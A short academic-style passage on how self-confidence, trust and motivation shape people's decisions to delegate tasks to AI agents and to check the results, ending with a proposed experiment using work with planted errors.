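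The concept of self-confidence needs more revision for agents, because being able to do a task is different from being able to check it. Someone who cannot write a program may still notice that its totals are wrong, while a lawyer who could write a brief may not have time to verify every citation in an agent's draft. Confidence in doing the task probably matters more when people decide whether to delegate, and confidence in checking the result matters more once the agent has finished.

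Of the three factors, motivation changes most when people hand whole tasks to an agent, because someone who is eager to delegate may still be unwilling to check the agent's work. A record of how they used the agent would make them look cooperative anyway. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey said that time pressure or the scope of their job kept them from thinking critically about the AI's output, so willingness to check depends on working conditions as well as character.

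The confidence-trust hypothesis does not cover how closely people check the result of a delegated task, but the survey suggests that trust and self-confidence affect this too, in opposite directions. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate their trust in an agent and their self-confidence, then giving them work from the agent with planted errors and recording which errors they find.
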